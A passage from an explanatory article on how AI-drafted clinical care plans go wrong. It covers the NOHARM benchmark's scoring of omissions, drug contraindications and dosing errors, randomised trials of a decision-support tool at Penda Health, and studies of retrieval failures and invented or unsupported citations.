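| Ultrasound scan of the kidneys | 3 | 1 | yes |
| Opioid for the pain | 1 | 24 | no |

The appropriate actions in the draft weigh 24 + 8 = 32, and all the appropriate actions weigh 41, so recall is 32/41, or 0.78. The needless scan adds 1 to the weight of the draft's actions, so precision is 32/33, or 0.97. The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean:

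$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.97 \times 0.78}{0.97 + 0.78} \approx 0.86$$

A partly covered action gets half credit. If the draft had told the woman to come back "if needed" without naming any warning signs, the grader might have given half credit for the return advice, which would have raised recall to 36/41, or 0.88.

Suppose all three raters had given the return advice a 9. Recall would drop to 32/57, or 0.56, and the case would score zero, because NOHARM's main score gives no credit for a plan with a severe error. If one rater had given it an 8, the omission would be moderate again. A single rating can therefore decide whether a plan scores well or scores zero. However, Wu and colleagues found that removing the rule that sets these scores to zero barely changed the ranking of systems.

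The team chose these weights because small changes to them left the ranking stable. The weights don't measure harm to patients, so a severe error is not literally 24 times as harmful as a mild one.

### How often systems made severe errors

Potentially severe errors occurred in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases for the four clinical retrieval tools and 8.9% to 24.6% for general models, according to *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026), a STAT News article. A hypothetical plan to do nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any system.

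More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Nearly every system had lower recall than precision, and omissions tended to make up a larger share of severe errors in systems that were weaker overall. Longer answers left out less, so NOHARM lowers the recall of answers longer than 1,573 characters (about 250 words) to prevent systems from raising their scores simply by writing more.

The do-nothing figure also helps interpret the others. Doing nothing leaves out every appropriate action, so if its harm comes only from omissions, about 37 of the 100 cases contained an action whose omission counts as a severe error. In the other 63, no system could make a severe omission. If 80% of the worst system's severe errors were omissions, it made a severe omission in about 20% of all cases, which is more than half of the cases where one was possible. For the best system, that share was at most about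 8%. When a patient needs something critical, the risk that the draft leaves it out is much higher than the headline rate.

Wu and colleagues argue that the comparison with doing nothing matters because many patients wait a long time for a specialist. This is a reasonable defence of using these systems when the alternative is no advice, but a primary care doctor who gets no answer from a specialist still has textbooks, guidelines and their own judgement. Being better than inaction is a low standard and doesn't show that a draft is safe to accept unread.

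Newer models may omit fewer actions, but Wu and colleagues found that scores on NOHARM had improved only modestly over successive models, while scores on medical licensing questions rose quickly. Among the stronger half of models, general capability scores were almost unrelated to the rate of severe errors. This is partly to be expected, since correlations shrink when all the models compared are good. Even so, a buyer can't assume that a model with a top score on a general test will produce complete plans.

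### When irrelevant details change

Each of the 100 cases has ten variants. For each case, specialists reviewed 20 LLM-generated changes, such as an addition to the patient's medical history, and picked ten that would alter the presentation but not their recommendations. A system's advice should therefore be equally good for all eleven versions of a case.

Every model did worse on the variants. Wu and colleagues also recorded each model's lowest score across the versions of each case. This score fell as they included more versions, and weaker models lost a larger share of their original score.

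Some of that fall would occur even if the wording never changed, because LLMs can give different answers to the same question, and the worst of ten answers will usually be worse than a typical one. The result still matters to a clinician, who normally enters one description and sees one plan. If a line about an old appendix operation happens to lead to a plan without the return advice, the clinician can't tell from that plan that another wording would have included it.

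### What changed after the first version

The first version of NOHARM, published in December 2025, compared 31 models with ten physicians and reported potential for severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases. The July 2026 version focuses on 20 recent LLMs and the four clinical tools, and compares them with 101 physicians in a randomised study. The highest rate rose to 24.6%, but this doesn't show that models became more dangerous, because the two versions tested different sets of systems.

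Palmer reports that the researchers first entered 100 questions by hand because the makers of the best-known clinical tools did not let them run automated tests. In June 2026 they published sample cases, the grading rubric and their code to show the companies how the test worked. The July version includes automated results for tools from OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health. It still does not include UpToDate's Expert AI.

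When cases are published, developers may train their models on the answers. To see whether they could detect this, Wu and colleagues deliberately trained two models on the public cases. Both scored almost perfectly on those cases but not on the private ones. None of the systems in the main comparison showed that pattern, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain their results.

### How far to trust the omission figures

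The graders may count an action as missing when a doctor would consider it implied. Suppose a plan recommends nitrofurantoin "if kidney function allows". A doctor would read this as an instruction to check kidney function, but a grader looking for a kidney function test might not find one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call the attribution of severe harm "inherently noisy".

They reply that the software graders match actions about as reliably as physicians do. On 1,410 judgements, agreement between the software and three physicians averaged a kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The physicians agreed with one another at 0.78. This is good evidence that the graders are not generally careless, but weaker evidence about severe omissions. Those are so rare that a few wrong matches could noticeably change the rate for a system that makes few of them.

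*No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) gives some reason to distrust LLM graders. It had five fairly small LLMs rate the harmfulness of 2,849 medical answers. One model's ratings for social harm averaged about twice those of the whole group, and another's ratings for false or outdated information averaged less than half the group's. This is less of a concern for NOHARM, where physicians decide how severe an error is and the software has only the easier task of looking for the action.

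The list of possible actions began as suggestions from eight LLMs, so it may be incomplete. If none of them suggested an important action, leaving it out may not count as an omission. A plan may also include a harmful action that isn't on the list without being penalized. Asking the models for bad recommendations as well as good ones reduces this second problem, but newer systems may recommend harmful actions that the eight didn't suggest. The share of severe errors that are commissions could therefore be somewhat higher than reported.

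Many of the omissions concern advice and follow-up. Doctors often tell patients when to return without a written reminder, so some of these omissions would never affect anyone, which is a reason not to treat every low recall score as dangerous. The severe errors are harder to dismiss this way, because they require three ratings of 9, and follow-up in NOHARM includes actions as urgent as sending someone to the emergency department.

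Wu and colleagues accept that relying on academic specialists is a limitation but defend expert agreement as the best available standard for judging treatment decisions. They also assigned specialists from different institutions to the same case where they could. Even so, a rural practice might reasonably omit a test that is easy to get at Stanford, or replace it with an earlier review.

Leaving cost out of the ratings favours plans that recommend more. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician who likes OpenEvidence, says that following all its recommendations for every patient would be "a huge waste of resources". Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa count needless tests and excessive follow-up as a form of harm. Wu and colleagues respond that many wasteful actions fall into their uncertain category. But an uncertain action has only a third of the weight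 of a mild error, so 24 of them would equal one moderate omission. A reviewer who adds everything NOHARM might reward could end up with an expensive plan that the patient can't follow.

All the cases came from outpatient care, and most were puzzling but not urgent. The rates may not apply to hospital patients, or to simple visits for which a primary care doctor would never consult a specialist. The authors respond that doctors already ask chatbots such questions, which seems fair. They also caution that the rates describe performance on the chosen cases and do not predict how often patients are harmed.

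Much of the public criticism comes from companies with a commercial interest. In a press release, OpenEvidence advised readers to take the benchmark "with a grain of salt" because it had not been peer reviewed, while promoting the finding that physicians in the study chose its tool more than other chatbots. Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of the company that owns UpToDate, told Palmer that some caution was warranted and that he wanted benchmarks that reflect real-world performance. The companies may still be right that test results differ from performance in the clinic. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved in NOHARM, told Spichak that there isn't enough evidence to say any of these systems improves patients' outcomes. Jonathan Chen, one of NOHARM's senior authors, concedes that benchmarks are not the final answer but values them because researchers can automate them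 and so partly keep pace with new models.

Implied actions and routine advice probably inflate the number of omissions, and the rates would differ in another setting. But omissions are such a large majority of the severe errors that they would still far outnumber commissions after a modest correction. A reviewer who checks only whether each line of a plan is correct will therefore miss the more common kind of severe error.

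### Looking for missing actions

Reviewers can also use NOHARM's five types of action as headings. Suppose blood tests show that a tired 68-year-old man has iron-deficiency anaemia. The draft recommends iron tablets, iron-rich food and another blood count in a month. These are reasonable, but the draft omits any investigation of the cause.

| Head | What the reviewer asks | What this draft leaves out |
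|---|---|---|
| Tests | Which result would explain the problem, or make a treatment safer? | a blood test for coeliac disease, which can prevent the gut from absorbing iron |
| Drugs | What should the patient start, stop or hold? | a decision about the ibuprofen he takes every day for his knee |
| Procedures | Does anything need a direct look, a sample or an operation? | a camera examination of the stomach and bowel |
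| Advice | What must the patient do, and what should make him seek help? | how to take the tablets, and which signs of bleeding are urgent |
| Follow-up | Who will act on each result, and by when? | what happens if his blood count doesn't rise |

The camera examination is the most serious omission. In a man of this age, a lack of iron often comes from slow bleeding in the gut, and bowel cancer is one possible cause. Iron tablets may correct the anaemia while the bleeding continues, so the repeat blood count could be mistaken for proof that the plan had worked.

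Reviewers can easily overlook a drug the patient should stop, because a draft reads like a list of things to start. For example, a draft may add iron for iron deficiency without discussing the patient's ibuprofen. Ibuprofen can make the stomach bleed, so this treats the deficiency but leaves a possible cause in place. The draft can omit ibuprofen even when the chart lists it, if the clinician gave the AI only the blood results.

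A care plan can include advice that is too vague to be much use. "Return if symptoms worsen" doesn't tell a patient taking iron tablets what to watch for. The tablets commonly turn stools dark, which is harmless, but sticky, tar-like stools can mean bleeding and need urgent attention. If nobody explains the difference, the patient may dismiss a possible sign of bleeding as a side effect.

Reviewers can also find omissions by asking what else each action in the draft requires. A new drug may need a blood test before or after it is started. For instance, an ACE inhibitor for high blood pressure usually calls for a check of kidney function and potassium within a couple of weeks. A test needs someone to read the result, and a referral needs a plan for the time until the appointment. The nivolumab draft lacked such a plan. It referred the patient to an allergist but didn't say what to do about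 the infusion that might come before the appointment.

A care plan can be right to leave one of the five headings empty. Most people with an uncomplicated urinary infection need no procedure, and adding one would make the plan worse. For each possible addition, the reviewer can ask what would happen to this patient if nobody did it before the next appointment. The anaemic man would lose little without advice about food, because his tablets contain far more iron than a change of diet would provide. But without the camera examination, a cancer could go undiagnosed for months.

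## Treatments that are wrong for the patient

A plan with nothing missing can still do harm if one of its treatments suits most people with the disease but not this person. Prescribers have to remember many such exceptions:

| Fact about the patient | Usual treatment | Why it is wrong here |
|---|---|---|
| Very poor kidney function | metformin for type 2 diabetes | the drug builds up and can make the blood dangerously acidic |
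| Liver disease | methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis | it can damage the liver further |
| Old age and frailty | a sedating antihistamine for poor sleep | it can cause confusion and falls |
| Weight of 38 kg | the full adult dose of paracetamol | the dose is too high for her size |
| Pregnancy | an ACE inhibitor for high blood pressure | it can harm the baby's kidneys |
| Penicillin allergy | amoxicillin for a chest infection | amoxicillin is a penicillin |
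| Already takes simvastatin | clarithromycin for a chest infection | it raises simvastatin levels, which can damage muscle |
| Wish to stay at home | hospital admission for pneumonia | the patient has declined it |

A current LLM can usually state any of these exceptions when asked, but applying one unprompted while writing a plan is harder.

### Knowing a rule and applying it

If a doctor asks an LLM whether metformin is safe for someone with failing kidneys, the question names both the drug and the kidney problem, so a warning is the most probable answer. If the doctor instead asks for a diabetes plan, the kidney result may be one line among hundreds in the record, and the words "type 2 diabetes" make metformin the most probable recommendation. The model then has to pick out the kidney result, connect it with metformin and change the recommendation, all without being prompted. This explanation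 is an inference from how LLMs write, but it fits what happens with real records.

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, by having it review the medicines of 277 adults in north-west England. The model worked from coded entries for diagnoses, prescriptions and tests, with no free-text notes or drug reference. An experienced clinician assessed each problem it raised and each change it proposed.

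The model flagged a problem in all 206 patients who, in the clinician's view, needed a change. But its answer was completely right for only 130 of all 277 patients (46.9%), and those 130 include patients it correctly left alone. The researchers identified 178 failures, of which only 25 (14%) were errors of fact. In the other 153, the model acted on uncertain information (51), applied a guideline without adjusting it to the patient (49), misunderstood how British healthcare works (30), or chose a sensible goal but an unsafe way of reaching it (23).

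In one case, a 56-year-old woman took two strengths of ramipril, a blood pressure drug, because no single tablet contains her dose of 3.75 mg. The model flagged this as a duplication and recommended stopping the 1.25 mg tablet, which would have cut her dose by a third. It made this error even though it had the relevant facts and its instructions explained that doctors often combine prescriptions to reach a dose.

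Other failures are less clear-cut. Coded records seldom give the reason for a decision, so the model sometimes lacked a fact it needed. Its prompt also required specific action and ruled out vague advice, which Normand and colleagues accept may have made it overconfident. The 86% therefore includes some failures that a fuller record or a different prompt might have prevented. The clinician saw the model's answers before judging each case, which probably increased agreement, so 46.9% may be too high.

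Fixed prescribing rules can also be wrong for a particular patient. Established safety indicators had flagged 73 patients in the sample, and the clinician thought the flagged problem needed no action in 22 of them. For beta-blockers in people with asthma, the clinician agreed with the flag in six cases out of ten. A reviewer who replaced the LLM with a list of rules would still have to judge whether each rule fitted the patient.

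### The wrong drug

The model's factual errors included inventing the contents of Monomil XL, a British brand of isosorbide mononitrate, which prevents angina. In three patients' reviews, the model mistook it for an opioid, a calcium channel blocker and a product containing the blood thinner clopidogrel. Looking the name up in a drug database would prevent this kind of error.

An 80-year-old woman with heart disease, kidney disease and documented frailty had stopped taking aspirin, a statin, an ACE inhibitor and a beta-blocker nine months earlier. The model recommended restarting all four. Each is standard treatment for heart disease, so a database would not have flagged the recommendation. The clinician judged it inappropriate for someone so frail, since the aim of care at that stage is often comfort rather than protection against future illness. The reason she stopped was not in her record,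 but stopping four heart drugs together looks more like a decision than an oversight.

The model also did not account for what patients might have chosen. One patient with depression and anxiety had sertraline, an antidepressant, listed as not being taken. In a coded record, a stopped prescription may be the only sign of a patient's wishes. The model recommended starting sertraline and did not mention that the patient might prefer talking therapy or already be having it.

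The researchers estimated that 48.3% of these failures would have caused no harm if someone had followed the advice without review, 43.5% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm. They rated one failure as potentially severe and none as likely to kill. Normand and colleagues point out that reviews of long-term medicines present fewer opportunities for serious harm than emergency prescribing, so these proportions may not apply to a hospital ward.

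The stakes are higher in intensive care. In *Large language models management of complex medication regimens* (2025), pharmacists reported life-threatening recommendations in 16.3% of their reviews of GPT-4's drug lists and 57.1% of their reviews of Claude-2's. The researchers ran those models in autumn 2023, so the results are now only of historical interest.

### The wrong dose or unit

Dosing is especially hard when the kidneys fail, because they remove many drugs from the body and a dialysis machine may then do part of that work. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) asked six free chatbots for antibiotic doses in three such cases between July and September 2025. The patients were a 25-year-old woman with sudden kidney failure, an 11-year-old boy on continuous dialysis and a two-year-old girl on unusually intensive dialysis. Six investigators entered identical questions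 and compared the answers with doses the team had agreed on from the research literature.

Agreement averaged 63%. OpenEvidence, a clinical search tool, reached 94%, while ChatGPT (then running GPT-5) reached 50% and Gemini 28%. The cases were difficult, and experts often accept a range of doses. Even OpenEvidence matched a standard hospital drug reference only 72% of the time, which suggests that the reference and the literature differ in places.

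A single chatbot's answers also varied, which disagreement among experts can't explain. When an investigator asked a chatbot the same question three times, the highest daily dose exceeded the lowest by an average of 50% for OpenEvidence and 469% for ChatGPT. In the most extreme case, the highest dose was eleven times the lowest.

Showing calculations did not make an answer more reliable. ChatGPT supported 15 of its 18 answers with equations describing how the body handles the drug, but OpenEvidence, which never used them, agreed best with the literature. ChatGPT never acknowledged uncertainty about its ability to answer, whereas Claude always did.

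Claude's answer for the two-year-old, who weighed 10 kg, gave an infusion rate in the wrong unit. It recommended 320 to 400 mg of the antibiotic meropenem a day by continuous infusion, at 13 to 17 mg per kilogram per hour. Dividing the daily dose by 24 gives 13 to 17 mg per hour for the whole child, or 1.3 to 1.7 mg per kilogram per hour. A nurse who set the pump to the stated rate would give the girl 3,120 to 4,080 mg a day.

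The literature supports 800 to 1,200 mg a day for her. The draft's daily total was less than half of what she needed, and its hourly rate would have delivered several times too much. A reviewer can find that the two figures contradict each other by converting one into the other, even without knowing the right dose of meropenem.

### Interactions and contraindications

An interaction is a harmful effect of one drug on another, and a contraindication is a condition that makes a drug unsafe. The number of possible interactions rises quickly with the number of drugs, from 10 pairs to check for five drugs to 105 for 15. The NHS patients' results fit this pattern. The model's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.83 for patients taking up to four drugs and 0.65 for those taking 15 or more. Patients taking more drugs were also older and had more diseases, and the researchers could not separate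 the effects of these three factors.

In 28 of the 206 patients who needed a change, every problem the model flagged was real, but it missed at least one other. Its omissions included folic acid, which patients on methotrexate need to limit side effects. More often, the model identified the danger but recommended a poor response. It correctly flagged naproxen, an anti-inflammatory painkiller, as a risk for a patient taking methotrexate, but recommended withholding the methotrexate. A rheumatologist had started that drug for a rheumatic disease, which could flare up without it. Calling the rheumatologist would have been safer.

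The failure the researchers rated potentially severe was similar. A 76-year-old woman with heart failure was taking verapamil, which can make heart failure worse, and the model recommended stopping it at once. But she also had atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and verapamil was probably keeping her heart rate down, so she needed a safer replacement before stopping it. The model's instructions included "Stop verapamil immediately" as an example of good advice about a different interaction, which may have encouraged this answer.

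Timing also matters when a contraindication is temporary. A 32-year-old woman on the combined contraceptive pill had a pregnancy recorded five months earlier, and the model recommended stopping the pill immediately. Stopping is correct during pregnancy, but hers might have ended. A severely obese woman had good reason to change from the same kind of pill, but the model proposed that she stop it before discussing an alternative, which would have left her with no contraception.

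Tests with simulated patients can cover far more drug combinations. *RxSafeBench* (2025) draws on a database of 6,725 contraindications and 28,781 interactions, builds some of them into invented consultations and asks models to choose the best drug from a list. This tests whether a model identifies a risk mentioned in conversation. It can't detect mistakes like those with verapamil and methotrexate, where the model identified the risk but got the next step wrong.

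Current models apply a threshold well when the prompt supplies it. In *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*, Yeh, Lin and colleagues (May 2026) gave four models 100 invented cases of chronic kidney disease and asked which protective drugs were missing. The prompt stated the eligibility limits for two drug types, and the models found 97% to 100% of the cases where a patient should have been taking one. These cases were short and had complete laboratory results, while the NHS patients came from a population averaging about 1,000 recorded events each. The contrast suggests that much of the difficulty is finding the relevant fact, though the kidney disease study also used newer models.

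The four models disagreed where guidelines offer no answer. ACE inhibitors and related drugs protect the kidneys of people who lose protein in their urine. The main international guideline recommends starting them down to an eGFR (an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter blood) of 15, compared with around 100 in a healthy young adult. Below 15, it neither recommends nor discourages starting. Yeh and colleagues made up a rule for their test that the drug should be started unless the record contained a specific reason not to, but they did not tell the models about it.

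| Model | Recommended starting the drug, of 20 patients with eGFR below 15 |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2 |

GPT-5.4 withheld the treatment only from the nine patients on dialysis. Gemini and DeepSeek also withheld it from others, citing the risk of high potassium or further kidney injury. Yeh and colleagues stress that recommending it for fewer patients is not an error here, since caution is defensible. But a patient with very advanced kidney disease may get a different plan depending on which model the clinic uses. The models gave a reason for every refusal, which a reviewer could assess. Some of their reasoning was wrong, with defects in 27% of DeepSeek R1's cases and none of GPT-5.4's.

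### Faulty calculations

Clinicians use calculators to estimate the risk of a stroke, grade liver disease or adjust a dose. MedCalc-Bench, the standard test of whether LLMs can do these calculations, covers 55 calculators. The model must read a description of a patient, choose the formula, extract the values and compute the result. According to *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026), the best score on a public leaderboard for models answering directly, without tools, was 34.8%.

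The audit argues that this figure mostly reflects how well models remember formulas and do decimal arithmetic. No doctor memorises the formula for APACHE-II, a severity score used in intensive care, and a small slip in a logarithm can push an answer outside the test's 5% margin. This is a good reason not to read 34.8% as a measure of clinical reasoning. The figure is still a concern for a chatbot that has no calculator, because a clinician who asks it for a score is relying on its memory and arithmetic.

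Some of the test's own answers were wrong too. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) removed 108 of the 1,048 cases, about one in ten, as faulty or obsolete. It also graded the choice of formula, the extraction of values and the arithmetic separately, since the final number alone isn't enough to identify which step failed. As with the actions in a plan, small error rates add up. If the errors are independent, 90% accuracy at each of the three steps gives 73% overall.

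Connecting the model to calculator software fixes only part of this. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) notes that in the original results, models still failed frequently when told which calculator to use, partly because they extracted the wrong values from the text. Suppose a patient weighs 154 pounds (70 kg) and needs the blood thinner enoxaparin at 1 mg per kilogram. If the chart gives the weight as "154" without a unit and the model assumes kilograms, it will recommend 154 mg instead of 70 mg. A calculator would correctly multiply the wrong weight and produce the same overdose. Repeating the arithmetic won't reveal the error, so the reviewer also has to check each input and its unit against the source record.

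### Details that should not change the plan

Only some facts about a patient should change the plan. A change is justified if the fact affects how well a treatment would work, how dangerous it would be or whether the patient could follow it. For example, a gene variant that makes the epilepsy drug carbamazepine dangerous is more common in people of Han Chinese or Thai ancestry, so it makes sense to test them for it before prescribing the drug. Low income can justify a cheaper equivalent drug for someone who can't afford the usual one, but it doesn't make a scan less necessary.

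Spelling and tone rarely have clinical meaning. A typing mistake in a doctor's prompt has none, but suddenly garbled writing in a patient's message can be a sign of a stroke.

Medicine has sometimes accepted unjustified differences in how it treats groups of patients. Until US kidney specialists abandoned the practice in 2021, equations for eGFR multiplied the result for Black patients, by 1.159 in one widely used version. That multiplier raises an eGFR of 27 to 31, above the minimum of 30 for taking metformin. Much medical text predates the change, so a model could have learned the old equation. Yeh and colleagues cite earlier research in which four commercial LLMs repeated similar race-based misconceptions.

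Normand and colleagues tested whether a patient's ethnicity changed the model's medication reviews. They added one line to each NHS record describing the patient as White, Asian or Black, left everything else unchanged and ran each version three times. The average scores were 0.472, 0.474 and 0.471, well within the variation expected by chance. This is encouraging evidence for one model and one task, but the experiment did not vary income, spelling or tone.

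Average scores can be equal even when patients are treated unequally. If the word "Black" improved the advice for ten patients and worsened it by the same amount for ten others, the average would stay the same. An average score also doesn't show whether one group's errors tend towards too much treatment and another's towards too little.

Irrelevant details did affect quality in two tests described earlier. GPT-5.1 was less accurate for patients described as homosexual, and every model did worse on NOHARM's variant cases. The details changed in NOHARM were mostly ordinary clinical facts, so the worse results there show general fragility more than bias against any group.

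A clinician can't detect such a bias by changing one word and comparing two drafts, because the drafts may differ only by chance. Across ten runs on an identical NHS record, the best and worst scores differed by 0.55 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Showing that the changed word caused a difference takes many runs of both versions and many patients.

### An LLM that checks the clinician's plan

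LLMs can also catch these errors when clinicians make them. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult, which runs GPT-4o in the background while a clinician fills in the record. It shows green for no concern, yellow for optional advice and red for a serious problem that the clinician must acknowledge. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. A yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate, so the clinician listened to his heart, heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

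Penda randomly gave half its clinicians the tool in early 2025. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits, with a sample of the records rated by 108 physicians who didn't know which clinicians had used the tool. After a month of adjustment, clinicians with the tool made 13% fewer treatment errors and 16% fewer diagnostic errors. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and employed several of the researchers, but the random allocation and blinded ratings make the result fairly credible.

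The tool prevented about one treatment error in every 14 visits. Together with the 13% reduction, this implies that physicians saw a treatment error in roughly 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Treatment errors included problems with follow-up and patient education as well as drugs, and two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed. Physicians still found a treatment error in 33.6% of the visits where the tool's final verdict on treatment was green.

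The tool also had trouble adapting general rules to individual patients. One clinician complained that it flagged injections in red even when the notes showed that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep tablets down. In another case, a woman in the first three months of pregnancy received a drug unsafe at that stage, and the tool didn't suggest a safer one. Penda's safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice itself caused harm.

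Fewer errors in the recorded plan may not make patients healthier. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran a randomised trial of an AI decision support tool at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025, with 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). An expert panel more often judged the recorded treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool (adjusted odds ratio 1.71). But treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it.

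WEMU reports the same result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That figure comes from an odds ratio of 0.77, which Agweyu and colleagues calculated after adjusting for the clinic and the clinician. The adjustment matters because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without. If a clinic like that has sicker patients, the raw percentages make the tool look worse than it is. The plausible range for the odds ratio, 0.55 to 1.08, includes 1, which would mean no effect. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

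Both studies tested a tool that comments on a plan written by someone who has examined the patient. They are weaker evidence about plans that an LLM drafts, because nobody may have considered the patient's circumstances before the draft appears. Even as a checker, the tool sometimes gave bad advice in its red alerts, which were its strongest warnings, so a clinician who followed every one would occasionally have replaced a good plan with a worse one. The trial's panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice mostly or definitely safe in 918, but somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 42.

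## Citations and guidelines that do not support the advice

A source cited in an AI-generated care plan may not exist, or may not support the sentence it accompanies. It may concern a different group of patients or have been replaced by a newer guideline. Even a sound, current source may support the advice less strongly than the plan's wording suggests.

### Where retrieval goes wrong

In retrieval, the software writes a search query, searches a collection of documents, selects passages from the results and writes an answer from them. Suppose a doctor asks for a blood pressure plan for a woman who is 14 weeks pregnant and mentions the pregnancy only in the last line of a long summary. If the software searches for "treatment of high blood pressure in adults", it will find general guidance, which often starts with an ACE inhibitor, a drug that can harm her baby. Even if the later steps work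 perfectly, the draft will still have a real, current citation for the wrong drug.

The search step commonly turns the query and every stored passage into vectors, long lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then ranks the passages by how closely their vectors point in the same direction as the query's:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{q \cdot p}{|q|\,|p|}$$

Here *q* is the query's vector and *p* is the passage's. A high score means the two texts cover similar subjects, but the passage may not answer the question. A passage recommending a drug may score much the same as one warning against it.

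Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, had 18 medical experts inspect each step of retrieval-augmented answers from GPT-4o and a small Llama model. Half of the 200 questions came from patients and half from exam-style cases, and each search returned 16 passages. Only 22% of the passages supported any essential part of the correct answer, and the 16 together covered just 33% of the essential content. Of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o cited, only 41% were relevant, and it used only about half of the relevant ones it received. Both models' answers were slightly less factual and less complete with retrieval than without it.

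These are old models with a standard search method, and Kim and colleagues got better results by rewriting the query and filtering out irrelevant passages. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes a dermatology system called CORA, which checks whether it has found enough evidence and, if not, rewrites the query and searches again. It found enough evidence within three rounds for only 45.5% of 4,855 exam questions. On those questions, retrieval added 8.6 percentage points to the accuracy of Gemma 3, the weakest model, and 0.3 points to GPT-5's. On cases published after the models' training ended, the gains were 22.7 and 3.4 points.

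Retrieval seems to help most when the model doesn't already know the answer and the search finds it. These comparisons excluded the questions for which CORA's search fell short, more than half of the total. A clinician reading a finished draft usually can't tell whether the search behind it succeeded.

### References that do not exist

Without retrieval, an LLM composes a reference by predicting a plausible author, title, journal and year. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reports that 195 of 2,736 references on orthopaedic guidelines (7.1%) were invented. Fewer than half were correct in all seven details checked, which included the authors, year and page numbers. The same paper cites higher invention rates, from 18% to 39.6%, for earlier models.

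The rate of invented references depends heavily on the product. *Trust, truth and transparency* compared nine AI models' references for surgical information. Five models, including Grok 4 and ChatGPT-5 in its thinking mode, invented none, while Grok 3 invented 34% of its references. Some of the invented references included made-up web addresses at respected institutions such as the Mayo Clinic.

A dead link may be invented, or it may have worked once. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) separated the two by checking whether the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had a copy. Across ten models and research agents answering general research questions, 5% to 18% of links were dead, and 3% to 13% had no archived copy and had probably never existed. In a separate test on health and medicine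 questions, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links were dead, compared with 7.1% of GPT-5.1's and 5.3% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

A long reference list doesn't protect against invented links. Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode, which searches in many steps and writes a long report, gave 113 links per question and had the highest share that were probably invented. Invented links are also the easiest citation fault to fix. When researchers gave three models a tool for testing links, fewer than 1% of the links in the final answers were confirmed dead. But such a tool can't check whether the page supports the advice.

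### Sources that do not back the sentence

In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built SourceCheckup, a system that compares statements with the pages cited for them, and used it to test seven LLMs on 800 medical questions. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported. In the study's preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), doctors reviewed 110 statements that the system had flagged as unsupported and agreed about 105 of them.

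A correct answer can come with a bad reference. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* reports that GPT-5 outscored senior residents on an orthopaedic exam, but a third of its references were invented or misrepresented their source. These faulty references accompanied both correct and incorrect answers.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues set a stricter test in *Verifiable by Construction* (September 2026). Fourteen models answered 222 questions written from four US guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. The models had to support every claim with a word-for-word quotation. Software checked that each quotation was genuine, and an LLM then judged whether it supported the whole claim. On a sample, the LLM's judgments agreed closely with those of two human annotators.

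| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims the quotation fully backed | Claims backed after a wider search of the guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Opus 5 scored low mostly because its quotations were too short. In one answer it advised counselling a pregnant woman about low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation", but the quotation covered only the aspirin and its dose. When the judge searched the guideline sections that Opus 5 had read, it found the missing support for 316 claims. If a quotation doesn't fully support the advice, a reviewer should therefore read the surrounding text before rejecting the advice.

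The conditions were favourable because the guidelines always contained the answer. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) examined 761,495 citations from ten models that searched the open web, and found that 30.6% distorted the source or had no basis in it. The questions covered many subjects besides medicine. GPT-5 had a failure rate of 42.3% and a Claude Haiku model 12.3%, roughly the reverse of the two companies' order in Zhang and colleagues' table. The two studies used different model versions and tasks, and a model that quotes a supplied guideline well may still misreport a web page.

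### Guidance for other patients

Zhang and colleagues call it "scope inflation" when a claim covers more people than its quotation, for example when advice for people with diabetes becomes advice for everyone. Their counts for the 14 models add up to 115 such claims among the 7,049 that had a genuine quotation, or 1.6%.

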